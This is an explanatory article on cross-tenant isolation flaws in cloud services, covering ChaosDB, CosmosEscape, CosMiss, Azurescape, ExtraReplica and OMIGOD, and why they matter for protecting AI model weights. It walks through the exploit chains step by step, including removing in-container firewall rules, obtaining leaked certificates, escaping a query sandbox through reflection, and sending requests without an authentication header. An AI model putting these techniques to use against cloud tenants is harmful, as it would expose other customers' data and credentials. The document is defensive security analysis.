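# Cross-tenant isolation flaws in cloud providers and AI hosting platforms

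## What separates one cloud customer from another

A cross-tenant isolation flaw is a defect in a cloud provider's own systems that lets one customer reach the data or machines of another. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, storage and ready-made software over the internet, and serve many customers from the same equipment. Each customer, with everything it runs and stores there, is a tenant. Since 2021 security researchers have published a series of cross-tenant flaws in databases, in platforms that host AI models and in the software that gives programs access to graphics processors (GPUs). These flaws matter particularly to AI developers, because many of them train and run their models on rented machines, and anyone who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model without its developer.

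### Shared machines, separate accounts

Providers share hardware among customers because it is cheaper. In its Azure documentation, Microsoft says that spreading costs over many customers is one of the main economic benefits of the cloud, but acknowledges that a customer's sensitive programs may then share a server with those of "an arbitrary and potentially malicious user". The British government's *Cloud Security Guidance* (2014, since withdrawn) warned that anybody with a credit card can sign up, so customers must accept that an adversary can legally buy the same service. Customers also share software in many managed services, which are databases, notebooks and similar products that the provider operates for them. The same program often serves many tenants.

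A customer who signs up gets an account, which Google Cloud calls a "project" and Azure a "subscription". Kuenzli's *How Should I Organize My AWS Accounts?* treats all three as the same kind of boundary. An account holds a customer's machines and data, a bill, and the rules about who may use what. AWS calls accounts the "foundational security boundary" of its cloud and recommends that companies open several, so that a mistake in one project does not affect the others. No account has access to any other by default, according to AWS's *Dedicated accounts structure*. Azure works in much the same way. Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation* states that all data belongs to some subscription, and each subscription depends on a single directory of users.

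The account boundary is the separation a customer gets from having its own account. Tenant isolation is a wider term for everything the provider does to keep tenants apart, including much that no customer can see or configure.

### The layers that do the separating

**Virtual machines.** A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, with its own operating system. One physical server runs several of them, and a program called the hypervisor divides the processor and memory among them and keeps each machine out of the others' share. Microsoft writes that all customer code on Azure runs in virtual machines. They cannot access the hardware directly, so the hypervisor passes their requests to a privileged host system on the same server. A small hypervisor leaves fewer places for mistakes, which is why AWS describes its own as "deliberately minimized".

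Breaking out of a virtual machine is hard but possible. *Mitigating Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2020), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), notes that two teams did it at a hacking competition in 2017. Microsoft has offered up to $250,000 for flaws in its hypervisor and acknowledges that an attacker who reached the host could fully access other customers' machines from there. A cautious customer can pay for a physical server to itself, but on Azure that server still shares its network and underlying storage with other customers' servers.

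**Containers.** A container packages a program with its files, and the operating system shows that program only part of the machine. Containers are lighter than virtual machines, but all containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A bug in that kernel, or in the software that starts containers, can let a program break out into the host, which is called a container escape. For this reason, the NSA and Kubernetes's *Multi-tenancy* both rate containers as weaker isolation than virtual machines. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running containers in bulk. For tenants who may run hostile code, AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends putting containers inside a very small virtual machine or behind a substitute kernel.

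Kubernetes groups containers into pods and runs the pods on machines called nodes. The nodes and the software that manages them make up a cluster. An operator can divide a cluster into namespaces and attach access rules to each, but Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a tenant. By default, every pod in a cluster can send traffic to every other pod, and that traffic is unencrypted. Giving each tenant its own nodes provides limited protection. An attacker who escapes from a container then finds only the containers and files on that node, but all tenants still share the cluster's management interface. A skilled attacker could use the permissions of the node's management agent, or of other pods on the node, to reach other tenants' nodes.

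**Virtual networks.** Tenants' machines also share cables and switches. A virtual network looks private to each tenant because software on the host inspects traffic and drops whatever the tenant may not send or receive. Microsoft blocks all traffic on every new Azure machine and then adds exceptions. Its filters also stop a machine from forging its address or receiving packets meant for another. This isolation depends on long lists of rules being correct. Microsoft has admitted that networks shared between tenants "have proven error-prone", and has been moving its services to a separate virtual network for each tenant.

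**Identity and metadata services.** The identity service controls what each user or program may request. Each one proves its identity, receives a token (a temporary digital pass) and presents it with every request. Before Azure grants access to a tenant's directory, it checks that the user exists, is still active and has a suitable role in that tenant. Programs need tokens too, but leaving a permanent password on a virtual machine is risky. Clouds therefore offer a metadata service, a fixed internal address where a machine can look up facts about itself, such as its name and network settings, and commonly fetch temporary credentials. Code that can send requests from a machine may therefore be able to obtain that machine's credentials and use all its permissions.

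A cloud provider's **control plane** is the set of systems that create, configure and authorize resources. When a customer orders a virtual machine, the control plane picks a server, starts the machine and connects its disks and network. (A Kubernetes cluster has a smaller control plane of its own.) Azure's central control-plane component, the fabric controller, sends commands to an agent on each server. The agents cannot open a connection back to the controller, which treats their replies as untrusted. These precautions matter because a control plane necessarily has power over many tenants at once. Sometimes that power comes from a platform-wide credential, which is a key, token or certificate that works for many or all tenants. Microsoft says it prefers credentials limited to one tenant "whenever possible", so that an attacker who finds another flaw does not also gain access to every tenant's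 data.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

A customer can write policies that control access within its account, such as one that lets only its research team read a certain store of files. The program that reads these policies and allows or denies each request belongs to the provider. AWS calls its version "AWS enforcement code". The code denies every request by default, gathers the policies that apply, and lets an explicit denial override any permission. A company can write faultless policies and still lose its data through a bug in the code that applies them, or through another of the provider's programs that reaches the data without checking them.

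Cloud providers call the division of security work between themselves and their customers the shared responsibility model. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the buildings up to the hypervisor, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the product. A customer who rents a virtual machine must patch its operating system and configure its firewall, while one who uses S3, AWS's file store, leaves the operating system and platform to AWS and manages only the data, encryption options and permissions. Even when the provider runs nearly everything, customers typically remain responsible for their data, user accounts and access policies, according to the NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024).

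A customer that hands over more work to its provider has fewer chances to make mistakes but relies more on software it cannot inspect. Audit reports cover how AWS separates its customers' accounts, and customers can read them under a nondisclosure agreement, according to AWS's *Principle 3*. Wiz, a security company whose researchers found several of the best-known flaws, complains in *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* that the industry has no baseline for tenant isolation and no standard for being open about it. Wiz sells cloud security and has an interest in making this complaint, but AWS's nondisclosure terms suggest that at least the part about openness has some merit.

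### Where a frontier model's weights sit

Frontier weights, the trained parameters of a leading AI model, are large files that exist in several places at once on a cloud. They are usually kept in object storage, a service that stores files in "buckets" and delivers them over the network to anyone with the right permission. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) lists model weights among what object storage typically holds. To run the model, a machine copies the files into its main memory, often by way of a disk, and then into the memory of its GPUs, which run the calculations. A company with many users repeats this on many machines. Backups add further copies, which may have looser permissions than the original.

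Different layers protect these copies. A bucket depends on the identity service and the storage software, with no hypervisor between it and other customers. Network disks also depend on the storage system, and on the network that connects it to the machines. Weights in main memory depend on the hypervisor, or on the kernel if other customers' containers run on the same machine. Weights in GPU memory depend on the GPU's hardware and drivers as well. A thief needs only one complete copy, so a single weak layer may be enough.

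Encryption offers only limited protection against isolation flaws. Azure encrypts stored data automatically, with keys that Microsoft manages unless the customer chooses otherwise. This protects the data if a disk is stolen, but it does little against a flaw that lets an attacker pass as the owner, because the storage service then decrypts the files for the attacker. The keys are therefore as sensitive as the model weights they protect. Customers can also encrypt files before uploading them and keep the keys elsewhere. The NSA points out that a failure of the provider's separation would then expose only unreadable data. This works well for backups but not for a model in use, because the machine running the model needs the weights in readable form.

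### What counts as a cross-tenant flaw

A cross-tenant flaw is a defect in what the provider builds or runs that lets one tenant read, change or execute something in another, without any mistake by the victim. Published definitions are similar but looser. Focal Security, a small security firm, defines it as a flaw in the provider's "shared infrastructure", which leaves unclear whether software that the provider wrote but the customer hosts is covered. In its 2020 guidance, the NSA rates "shared tenancy vulnerabilities" as rare and hard to exploit, and its examples are mostly breakouts from hypervisors and containers. At the time, the agency knew of no reported isolation failure at any major cloud. Five invented cases show what the stricter definition includes and excludes.

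If a company sets a bucket to "public" and a stranger downloads the contents, the company has misconfigured its storage. This is not a cross-tenant flaw, because the provider's code applied the policy it was given. The NSA calls this kind of misconfiguration the most common cloud weakness, and cites a large defence contractor that left sensitive data and login credentials in publicly accessible storage in 2017.

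If a thief steals an access key from an engineer's laptop and logs in with it, that also doesn't count as an isolation flaw, even if the engineer did nothing careless. There must be a defect on the provider's side, and here the identity service correctly accepted a valid key. If a bug had let the thief read the same key from the provider's own database, that bug would count.

A faulty database gateway is the clearest example of a cross-tenant flaw. Suppose every request to a managed database passes through a gateway that checks whether the token and the database belong to the same tenant. If a bug makes the gateway skip this check, any customer can open any other customer's data, even if the victim's policies are perfect. ChaosDB, a flaw in Azure's Cosmos DB that came to light in August 2021, is a flaw of this kind. It gave any Azure user full control of other customers' databases, according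 to Wiz's *Case Study* (2023).

The provider's agent inside a customer's machine is harder to classify. Many clouds install small management programs on the virtual machines they rent out, but under the shared responsibility model the customer is responsible for patching the inside of the machine. The definition depends on who built the software, so a bug in the agent that lets another tenant in does count. One example is OMIGOD, a group of flaws from 2021 in an agent that Microsoft put on customers' Linux machines. The customer may not even know that the agent is there. Once the provider has released a fix and told its customers to install it, a machine that stays unpatched for months is exposed partly through its owner's neglect. That later exposure falls outside the definition, although the original flaw remains inside it.

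A dishonest employee of the provider who copies a customer's files is an insider threat rather than a cross-tenant flaw, because no other tenant is involved and the software may have worked as designed. The NSA accordingly lists malicious administrators as attackers rather than vulnerabilities, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends different measures against them, such as background checks in proportion to a person's access. Providers also set technical limits. Microsoft says that its engineers have no standing access to customer data and get it only when necessary, under supervision. AWS goes further and says that its current generation of servers, Nitro, has no mechanism by which any member of staff could read a customer's memory or encrypted disks. It has said the same of data that customers send to a GPU, as AWSInsider (2024) reported. These are the companies' own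 accounts of their systems, and whether they are accurate matters to the owner of a set of model weights, because a copy stolen by an employee is as usable as one stolen by a rival tenant.

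## Managed databases that held every customer's keys

Companies use Azure Cosmos DB, one of Microsoft's main managed databases, to store the data behind chatbots, web applications and online shops. Researchers at Wiz broke the isolation between its customers in August 2021, in an attack they called ChaosDB, and again in November 2025, in one they called CosmosEscape. The attacks began in different parts of the product, but both led to credentials that opened other customers' databases.

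A customer's Cosmos DB databases sit in a Cosmos DB account within the customer's Azure subscription. Every Cosmos DB account has a primary key, a secret string that lets any program holding it read, change or delete everything in the account. Wiz's *ChaosDB explained* compares it to the root password of a traditional database. A stolen primary key works until the owner replaces it.

### Why a provider holds such powerful keys

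The gateway in front of a managed database fetches data for many customers, so it needs access to each of their databases. The simplest way to provide this is to give the gateway a platform-wide credential. Any gateway machine can then serve any customer, and new customers need no special setup.

A safer arrangement is to give the gateway a separate credential for each tenant, or even for each request, and to have another system decide whether to issue it. This is slower and harder to build, because the other system must check each time whether the gateway has a good reason to open that particular database. Customers would notice no difference unless an attacker took over a gateway. The attacker would then get only the data of the tenants whose queries that gateway was handling, instead of the data of every tenant on the platform.

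Platform-wide credentials include certificates, decryption keys and signing keys. A certificate with its private key lets a program prove its identity to other programs. A decryption key opens secrets the provider has encrypted. A signing key marks requests as genuine so other systems accept them. ChaosDB depended on certificates, one of which also worked for decryption, and CosmosEscape depended on a signing key. Login systems have a similar weakness when they accept the same identity token in every tenant.

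### ChaosDB: from a notebook to other customers' keys

In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter Notebook to Cosmos DB. A notebook is a web page where a user writes and runs code next to text and charts. The code ran in a container on Microsoft's machines, with the credentials for the customer's own database already in place. By design, customers could run any code they liked there, so security depended on what that code could reach.

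**Root in the container.** Notebook code was meant to run as an ordinary user with few rights. But each programming language had its own helper process, and the one for C# ran as root, the administrator account with full control of a system. Wiz researchers Nir Ohfeld and Sagi Tzadik noticed this and used C# code to give themselves permanent root access. At this point they controlled only their own container. A later Wiz case study describes this step as root access to the host machine, but the much more detailed original walkthrough shows root only inside the container.

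Firewall rules stopped the container from contacting three internal destinations, including the metadata service. Microsoft had put these rules inside the container, where root can delete them, so the researchers deleted them. Wiz argues that the rules should have been enforced outside the container, and it is hard to disagree, because rules inside it protect only against attackers who haven't become root.

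The researchers then queried the metadata service from a Linux container, and it returned details of a Windows machine in an Azure subscription they did not own. They concluded that the details described the host, a Microsoft machine in a shared environment. The internal services apparently could not distinguish the host's requests from those sent by a customer's container running on it.

WireServer, another of the blocked destinations, is an internal service that supplies each Azure virtual machine with settings for its management software. Some of these settings are encrypted, and WireServer also supplies the certificates needed to decrypt them. It encrypts its reply with a certificate that the caller provides, but it did not check who had made that certificate, so the researchers used one they had made themselves. They expected one key pair but received 25 Microsoft certificates with their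 private keys.

One of these certificates gave access to Service Fabric, a Microsoft system similar to Kubernetes that runs programs across a cluster of machines. The researchers queried the regional cluster and got a list of more than 500 Cosmos DB instances, including other customers'. Each entry contained the customer's primary key, a login token for the notebook and a password for the notebook's storage, all encrypted. The encryption gave little protection because WireServer had sent the attacker a second certificate, in the same bundle, that decrypted these credentials for every customer.

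With these secrets, an attacker could read and change other customers' databases, run code in their notebooks and alter their saved files. Wiz also opened internal storage that held hundreds of gigabytes of logs and other records about how Cosmos DB worked. In some of the logs, it found references to Service Fabric clusters reachable from the internet. Wiz scanned Microsoft's network and found more than 100 of them. It logged in to clusters in several regions with the certificate it already had, so an attacker who had copied that certificate would no longer have needed the notebook.

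### How many customers ChaosDB exposed

Wiz reported the flaw on 12 August 2021 and saw two days later that Microsoft had disabled the notebook feature. By 16 August some of the stolen credentials no longer worked. Microsoft paid Wiz $40,000. According to Wiz's timeline, Microsoft's security team confirmed on 23 August that the flaw affected several thousand customers. Wiz's *ChaosDB*, the first public announcement, says that Microsoft told more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers to replace their keys.

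Microsoft's *Update on Vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) refers only to "a subset" of customers, without giving a number. Microsoft warned those who were actively using notebooks or had created an account between 7 and 13 August, when the researchers were active. Wiz thought this was too narrow because it believed the flaw had been exploitable for at least several months and possibly years, during which anyone else who found it could have collected keys.

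From February 2021, Microsoft switched notebooks on by default for every new Cosmos DB account, and switched them off again if the customer did not use them within three days. An attacker could have stolen the account's primary key during those three days and used it long afterwards. In 2022 Microsoft reported that 99.8% of Cosmos DB customers did not use notebooks. If the share was similar in 2021, most of the customers who received a warning had probably never used the feature that put them at risk.

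Microsoft searched its logs for the researchers' activity and for similar past events. It found no unauthorized access except the researchers' own, and said that neither they nor anyone else had accessed customer data. Wiz said it had proved it could get full control of thousands of companies' databases. Both statements can be true if the researchers took keys without reading any records, although Wiz's timeline includes the phrase "unauthorized access to Cosmos DB accounts". Microsoft did not say how far back its logs went.

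Disabling the notebook did not cancel the stolen keys, so customers had to replace them themselves. Microsoft also advised customers to restrict access to their own networks and to use role-based access control, under which each person or program logs in with its own identity and gets only the permissions it needs. CERT-EU's *Microsoft* (2021), an advisory from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, noted that customers who did this could sometimes turn off their account keys. Microsoft still offers both methods. Its *Azure Cosmos DB Blog* says that account keys work as long as key-based login is enabled, but recommends identity-based access for live projects.

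### What Microsoft changed after 2021

Microsoft kept the notebook feature off while it redesigned its security. It also said it was "actively exploring" further safeguards, including an updated threat model (a list of the attacks a system should withstand) and better monitoring for unintended access to data.

The new notebooks ran in temporary workspaces, which Azure deleted along with their contents within an hour. In October 2022 another security company, Orca Security, found a flaw, later known as CosMiss, in this version. A change made that August had caused an internal service to stop checking who was sending requests. Microsoft fixed the flaw two days after Orca reported it (Microsoft, 2022).

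According to Microsoft, CosMiss would have done little damage even if someone had exploited it. An attacker needed the random 128-bit identifier of a session that was still running, which would be practically impossible to guess within an hour. With the identifier, the attacker could have read and changed one customer's notebooks during that session, but not run them or reached the data in the customer's Cosmos DB account. The missing login check was a serious mistake, but the redesign seems to have limited the harm by leaving much less for an intruder to find. At least one other part of Cosmos DB also turned customers' input into running code.

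### CosmosEscape: from a query to a key for every account

Gremlin is a query language for data about connections, such as who knows whom in a social network. Cosmos DB offers it alongside interfaces for SQL, MongoDB and Cassandra. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes a Gremlin error message that came from .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, although most open-source Gremlin software runs on Java. The researchers inferred that Microsoft had written its own Gremlin engine.

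A typical SQL engine matches each query to a fixed set of built-in operations. Many Gremlin engines, including the one in Cosmos DB, instead translate the query into program code and run it inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that is supposed to allow only harmless operations. Cosmos DB's sandbox did not adequately restrict reflection, a .NET feature that lets a program look up and use other code while it is running. A query could therefore use reflection to reach functions that the sandbox was meant to block.

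With some help from an early version of Wiz's AI system for finding flaws, the researchers first used this to read files on the server, then to write files and finally to run any code they wanted. They did all of it through queries to a Gremlin database they owned, starting with its ordinary key. The Hacker News' *Azure Cosmos DB Flaw Exposed Platform-Wide Key That Could Access Any Database* (2026) notes that Wiz has not published whether the attack needed anything else. As proof, Wiz published a query result containing the name of Microsoft's server, but not the query itself. It reserved the full attack for a talk by Yuval Avrahami and Lior Maman at the Black Hat USA security conference on 6 August 2026.

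The researchers' code was now running on what Wiz calls the DB Gateway, a service that carries out queries for many tenants on shared clusters. The customers' databases were elsewhere, and the gateway logged in to each one with the account's primary key, as a customer's own program would. It could retrieve each key when a query arrived, so it did not need to store millions of them.

To retrieve a primary key, the gateway used a signing key, which it obtained with credentials available on the cluster. Wiz found that this signing key, which it named the Cosmos Master Key, could retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account, not only the one the gateway was serving. It worked in any region and for any of the four query interfaces, so the flaw in Gremlin exposed even companies that had never used Gremlin. The signing key also worked through addresses that anyone on the internet could reach,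 so an attacker could have copied it and continued from somewhere else.

An attacker with this key still had to know which accounts to ask for. The Config Store, a directory in each region, listed every Cosmos DB account there by name, along with its subscription, tenant, network settings and tags. It was itself a Cosmos DB database, so the master key could open it too. An attacker could then target a specific company by searching the directory for its tenant identifier, listing its databases and retrieving the key to each one.

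Some of Microsoft's own products also keep data in Cosmos DB, and Wiz calls their databases "potentially accessible", though it does not report opening any of them. Wiz lists Teams, Copilot and Entra ID, which handles logins for Azure customers, among these products. According to The Hacker News, the stored data includes Teams messages and the questions people have put to Copilot.

Wiz's claim that it could have taken over every database is an inference from what the key could do, since nobody would expect it to test the key on every customer. The inference seems sound, and Microsoft did not dispute it in the statement it supplied for Wiz's article. Wiz had a commercial interest in a dramatic result, especially since by 2026 it belonged to Alphabet, whose Google Cloud competes with Azure. But two outside researchers took the finding seriously in a Reuters report, which Claims Journal published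 as *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026). One of them, Vaisha Bernard of the Dutch company Eye Security, said that a hacker who had found the flaw first could have caused "some pretty serious damage". Microsoft did not say how many customers could have been affected.

### Why private databases were exposed too

Cosmos DB customers can limit access to certain internet addresses or cut a database off from the public internet. CosmosEscape bypassed these limits because the DB Gateway enforced them. Many would expect them to stop a thief who has the right key but connects from a blocked address. The gateway looked up a database's network settings in the Config Store and refused connections that broke the rules. An attacker who controlled the gateway was already past this check and could connect to private databases directly.

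The researchers could also write to the Config Store. Wiz says this suggested an attacker might change customers' network settings and open a private database to outside access, but it does not report trying this on anyone else's account.

Microsoft had recommended these network restrictions after ChaosDB, and they would at least have hindered someone using a stolen key from the open internet. But a company that followed the advice perfectly in 2021 remained exposed to CosmosEscape, because the attacker controlled the program that enforced the restrictions.

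It is less clear whether turning off account keys would have helped. The attack yielded a primary key, which should be useless on an account with keys turned off, but an attacker in control of the gateway might have found a way around that setting too. Wiz wrote that "any" account was vulnerable, and its article does not discuss this case.

### Two days to block the attack, eight months to remove the key

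Wiz reported CosmosEscape to Microsoft on 20 November 2025. Microsoft acknowledged the report the same day and closed the route through Gremlin on 22 November with an urgent fix to the running system. Microsoft finished removing the master key in July 2026, and Wiz published its findings on 30 July. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) describes the key's removal as six months of work, but by these dates it took about eight.

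The gateway's dependence on the master key plausibly explains the delay. The gateway used this key whenever it needed a customer's primary key, so deleting the master key would have stopped the service. Microsoft had to give the gateway a new way to get access and deploy it in every region while keeping the databases running, including those behind its own products. A software developer quoted by InfoQ made the same point in reply to complaints that Microsoft had been slow.

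Still, the master key existed throughout those eight months. Another route into the gateway would have led to it again, and customers did not know this until late July. Microsoft says it ran extensive penetration tests, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, and found no similar route. It also says it strengthened how its services identify themselves to one another and added network protections, monitoring and detection.

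Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorized activity apart from Wiz's tests. It said that no customer data had been accessed and that customers did not need to do anything. Outsiders cannot judge how much the review covered because, as InfoQ points out, neither company has said when the flaw entered the service or what period the logs spanned. An attacker with the real signing key might also have looked much like the gateway, unless the logs recorded where each request came from.

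Microsoft issued statements on its security website about the earlier flaws, ChaosDB and CosMiss, but none about CosmosEscape, which also has no entry in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft's position is known only from what it told Wiz and journalists. Some of the developers InfoQ quotes were uneasy about this. Under the shared responsibility model, the repair was entirely Microsoft's job, and customers had to take its word that the repair had worked.

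### Was it the same fault twice?

The Hacker News describes CosmosEscape as technically separate from the two notebook flaws. It began in a different feature, exploited a different programming mistake and exposed a different secret. Nothing suggests that Microsoft's 2021 fix failed.

The underlying design was much the same, however. Both times, code that a customer controlled ran on a machine that could obtain credentials for other customers. The machine could also list those customers, so an attacker would know whose databases to open. The network restrictions failed in similar ways too. In 2021 they were inside the container that the researchers had taken over, and in 2025 they were inside the gateway. The flaws in the sandbox and the C# process were ordinary bugs of the kind any large system will contain, but they became serious because the machines had access to other customers' credentials.

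CosmosEscape appears to repeat the design fault behind ChaosDB on a larger scale. The 2021 ChaosDB attack reached customers through the clusters that ran notebooks, one region at a time, although a single certificate worked in several regions. In the 2025 CosmosEscape attack, one key covered the whole service, including customers who did not use the faulty feature.

The published accounts do not establish whether the master key already existed in 2021. If it did, Microsoft either missed it in its review after ChaosDB or left it in place. If it did not, Microsoft created a key to every customer's database after learning how dangerous such credentials were.

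Microsoft's 2026 repair was more thorough than its 2021 repair because it removed the shared credential itself. In 2021 Microsoft had removed the feature that led to the shared credentials and had customers replace their keys. The 2026 change should limit the damage from the next flaw in the gateway, but probably won't eliminate it. A gateway that works for many tenants still needs some way to open their databases, and an intruder might capture the access it receives for each query. Microsoft's statement does not describe the new system in enough detail to tell whether this is possible.

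### The same pattern in containers and PostgreSQL

Two other Azure flaws from the same period help to separate what was peculiar to Cosmos DB from what is more general.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, disclosed Azurescape in September 2021. It affected Azure Container Instances, a service that runs customers' containers without requiring them to manage any machines. Yuval Avrahami, who later worked on CosmosEscape at Wiz, found that the service started containers with a 2016 version of a common tool, which had a publicly known flaw that let him escape from his container to the node it ran on. That alone did not expose other customers, because each customer's containers had a node to themselves. But all the nodes belonged to a shared Kubernetes cluster, and the cluster's management software attached a powerful token to routine instructions it sent them. Avrahami could read the token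 from his node and use it to control the entire cluster. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no unauthorized access to customer data. The container was a weak barrier, as the NSA's rating of containers would suggest, but it was the token that exposed other customers. The certificates in ChaosDB exposed customers in the same way, though across several regions rather than one cluster.

ExtraReplica, which Wiz disclosed in April 2022, let an attacker copy other customers' databases without a stolen key. It affected one version of Azure's managed PostgreSQL service. Wiz first found a way to run commands on the server behind its own database. That server could reach other customers' servers over an internal network, even if their firewalls blocked strangers on the internet. Each server had an account for replication, the copying of a database to a standby machine, which accepted anyone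 with a certificate in the right name. But the check allowed extra text after that name, so Wiz could get a genuine certificate for a web address of its own that contained the expected name and use it to copy another customer's whole database. Microsoft fixed the flaw within two days of the report in January 2022 and said that no customers had been affected. Databases inside a customer's private virtual network were out of reach, so customers' own network settings could protect them from ExtraReplica, unlike CosmosEscape.

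A platform-wide credential is common in these attacks but not essential. In all four, a customer gained more control than intended over a machine that the provider ran, and that machine could communicate with systems that served other customers. The only remaining protection was an identity check. In ChaosDB, Azurescape and CosmosEscape, the attacker could pass it by taking a real credential that was valid for too many tenants, while in ExtraReplica a careless check accepted an unrelated certificate.

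### Scoring the failures with PEACH

Wiz published the PEACH framework in 2022 for examining such services before attackers do. The reviewer starts with the interface that a service offers its customers. The risk is higher if the service runs customers' code or complicated queries rather than a few simple commands, and if all tenants share the interface rather than each having a separate copy. The reviewer then identifies the kind of barrier behind the interface, such as a container or a virtual machine, and checks how well the provider has built it. That last check covers privilege, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene, which give PEACH its name.

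ChaosDB shows why the last step is necessary. Wiz found a gap under all five headings, even though it believes each customer's notebook ran in a container inside a virtual machine, which sounds like strong isolation. The table compares these gaps with the answers to the same questions for CosmosEscape.

| What PEACH asks for | Wiz's findings on ChaosDB | The same question for CosmosEscape |
|---|---|---|
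| Privilege: each tenant's environment has only the permissions it needs | The tenant's machine had access to a shared administrative certificate | The gateway could use a key that retrieved any account's primary key |
| Encryption: each tenant's data and secrets have their own key | One shared key encrypted the tenants' access keys | Unclear, because the public accounts do not describe how Microsoft encrypted the primary keys |
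| Authentication: each tenant has its own credentials, and the service checks them | An internal server accepted a certificate that the researchers had made themselves | One signing key was valid for every tenant |
| Connectivity: machines cannot contact each other unless they need to | The firewall was inside the container, which could reach the cluster's management system | The signing key worked through public internet addresses |
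| Hygiene: no unnecessary secrets or tools are left lying around | The tenant could obtain unrelated certificates and keys | Partly a gap: credentials on the cluster led to the signing key, but the gateway needed them to work |

Azurescape's worst weakness was excessive privilege, because a token sent to one customer's node could be used to control the whole cluster. ExtraReplica's weaknesses were in connectivity and authentication, since customers' servers could connect to one another and did not check certificates properly.

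The entry on hygiene for CosmosEscape points to a difficulty with the framework. Some of the ChaosDB certificates didn't need to be on a notebook's host, and Microsoft could have removed them without changing how notebooks worked. The gateway's access to the signing key, however, was part of the design. A reviewer looking for forgotten secrets might have overlooked it, and Microsoft took eight months to remove it. In its article on CosmosEscape, Wiz therefore argues that a shared service should put at least one strong barrier around anything that runs a tenant's code or queries, treat everything inside as if it belonged to the tenant, and keep privileged credentials outside. The DB Gateway would have failed this stricter test even before anyone found the hole in its sandbox, because Gremlin queries ran as code on the same machines that could fetch every customer's key.

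PEACH has not been shown to predict which services will fail. Wiz applied it to ChaosDB after breaking in, when it already knew where the gaps were, and a fair test would also need scores for services that have not failed. Customers can't easily supply these scores, because most of PEACH's questions concern internal keys and networks that only the provider can see. As InfoQ suggests, they can instead ask a provider where it keeps credentials that work for more than one tenant and what it would take to remove them.

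## Management agents and identity tokens that reach into customers' accounts

A company that avoids managed databases and runs everything on its own virtual machines still gives its cloud provider ways into its account. The provider installs management agents on those machines, issues tokens that let its own services act on behalf of the company's staff, and offers tools, such as chart builders, that fetch data with permissions the company has granted them. The company can rarely inspect how these work. Security researchers have found serious faults in all three since 2021, and in 2023 a Chinese espionage group used forged tokens to read American officials' email.

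### OMIGOD: root access without a password

Open Management Infrastructure (OMI) is an open-source program, sponsored by Microsoft, that collects statistics from Linux machines and manages their configuration. Azure installed it on a customer's Linux machine whenever the customer switched on one of several services. Wiz's *“Secret” Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021) gives a partial list of eight: Azure Automation, Automatic Update, Operations Management Suite, Log Analytics, Configuration Management, Diagnostics, HDInsight and Container Insights. Customers agreed to log collection during set-up, but Azure did not tell them that this would install a new program. Azure's web portal did not mention OMI either, so customers had no easy way to find out which machines had it.

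OMI could run a command for any user of the machine, with that user's rights. A Linux program that switches between users generally has to run as root, and OMI's server did. Microsoft had put a second program, running as an ordinary user, in front of the server to receive requests. According to Wiz's *OMIGOD*, the server could not reliably identify a request's sender on its own, so it relied on the user ID that the front program attached.

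On Linux, root is user number 0. OMI set the sender's user number to 0 at the start of every connection and was supposed to replace it after checking the sender's password. It correctly refused requests with a wrong password, but a request without an authentication header, the line that carries the password, skipped the check. The number stayed at 0, and the server ran the command as root. Wiz points out that starting with an invalid user number would have prevented this.

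This flaw, CVE-2021-38647, let a stranger take over a machine across a network and is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The other three, CVE-2021-38645, CVE-2021-38648 and CVE-2021-38649, only let someone who already had limited access to a machine become root. CVE-2021-38648 resembled CVE-2021-38647 but came from a separate error, in which the front program passed on certain requests with the same zeros attached before the sender had logged in.

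### Which machines strangers could reach

An outsider could exploit CVE-2021-38647 only if OMI was listening for requests from the network. It did so by default when customers installed it as a standalone package, or when it came with Azure Configuration Management or System Center Operations Manager, a Microsoft server management product that many companies run on premises. Microsoft's *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021) also describes the remote flaw as affecting only customers whose management tools enabled remote access to OMI. Most of the Azure services that installed OMI, including Log Analytics, did not expose it to the network.

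Wiz found more than 65% of a small sample of Azure tenants at risk, a figure that covers all four flaws. The share that outsiders could have attacked over a network must have been lower, because most services did not expose OMI to a network. Wiz also estimated that the flaws affected thousands of customers and millions of machines, but did not explain how it got these numbers.

### Who had to install the fix

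Wiz reported the flaws on 1 June 2021. On 12 August Microsoft added the fix to OMI's public source code under the label "Enhanced Security", but it did not release a corrected version until 8 September. For almost four weeks, anyone who compared the old code with the new could have worked out how to attack machines whose owners had no official patch.

After the public announcement on 14 September, Microsoft's first instructions failed because Azure's Linux machines were not configured with the download location for the new version. A day later, Azure was still putting the old version on new machines. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Azure users will have to patch these worrying security flaws* reported that Microsoft would update six of the affected services itself and leave seven to customers. In *Microsoft Releases Security Update for Azure Linux Open Management Infrastructure* (2021), the US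 cybersecurity agency CISA passed on Microsoft's message that customers "must update vulnerable extensions". After complaints, Microsoft promised to update OMI automatically by 22 September wherever an Azure service had installed it. Customers who had installed OMI themselves, and users of some other products, still had to update it by hand. Wiz saw a gap in the shared responsibility model, because it was unclear who should patch a program that customers did not know they had.

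Attackers were faster, and by 17 September Wiz was reporting widespread attempts to take over machines by cryptocurrency miners and by Mirai, a network of hijacked machines that floods websites with traffic. SecurityWeek added that Mirai closed OMI's network port after getting in, apparently to keep rival attackers out. Wiz did not count the machines that attackers had taken over, so the damage is hard to judge.

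### Was OMIGOD a cross-tenant flaw?

This was arguably not a cross-tenant flaw, because Azure's separation between tenants did not fail. The attacker targeted one machine at a time through the victim's own network, as with a bug in any server software, and did not have to be an Azure customer. Azure also blocks traffic to new machines by default, so if a machine was reachable from the internet, someone at the victim had probably approved a rule allowing it.

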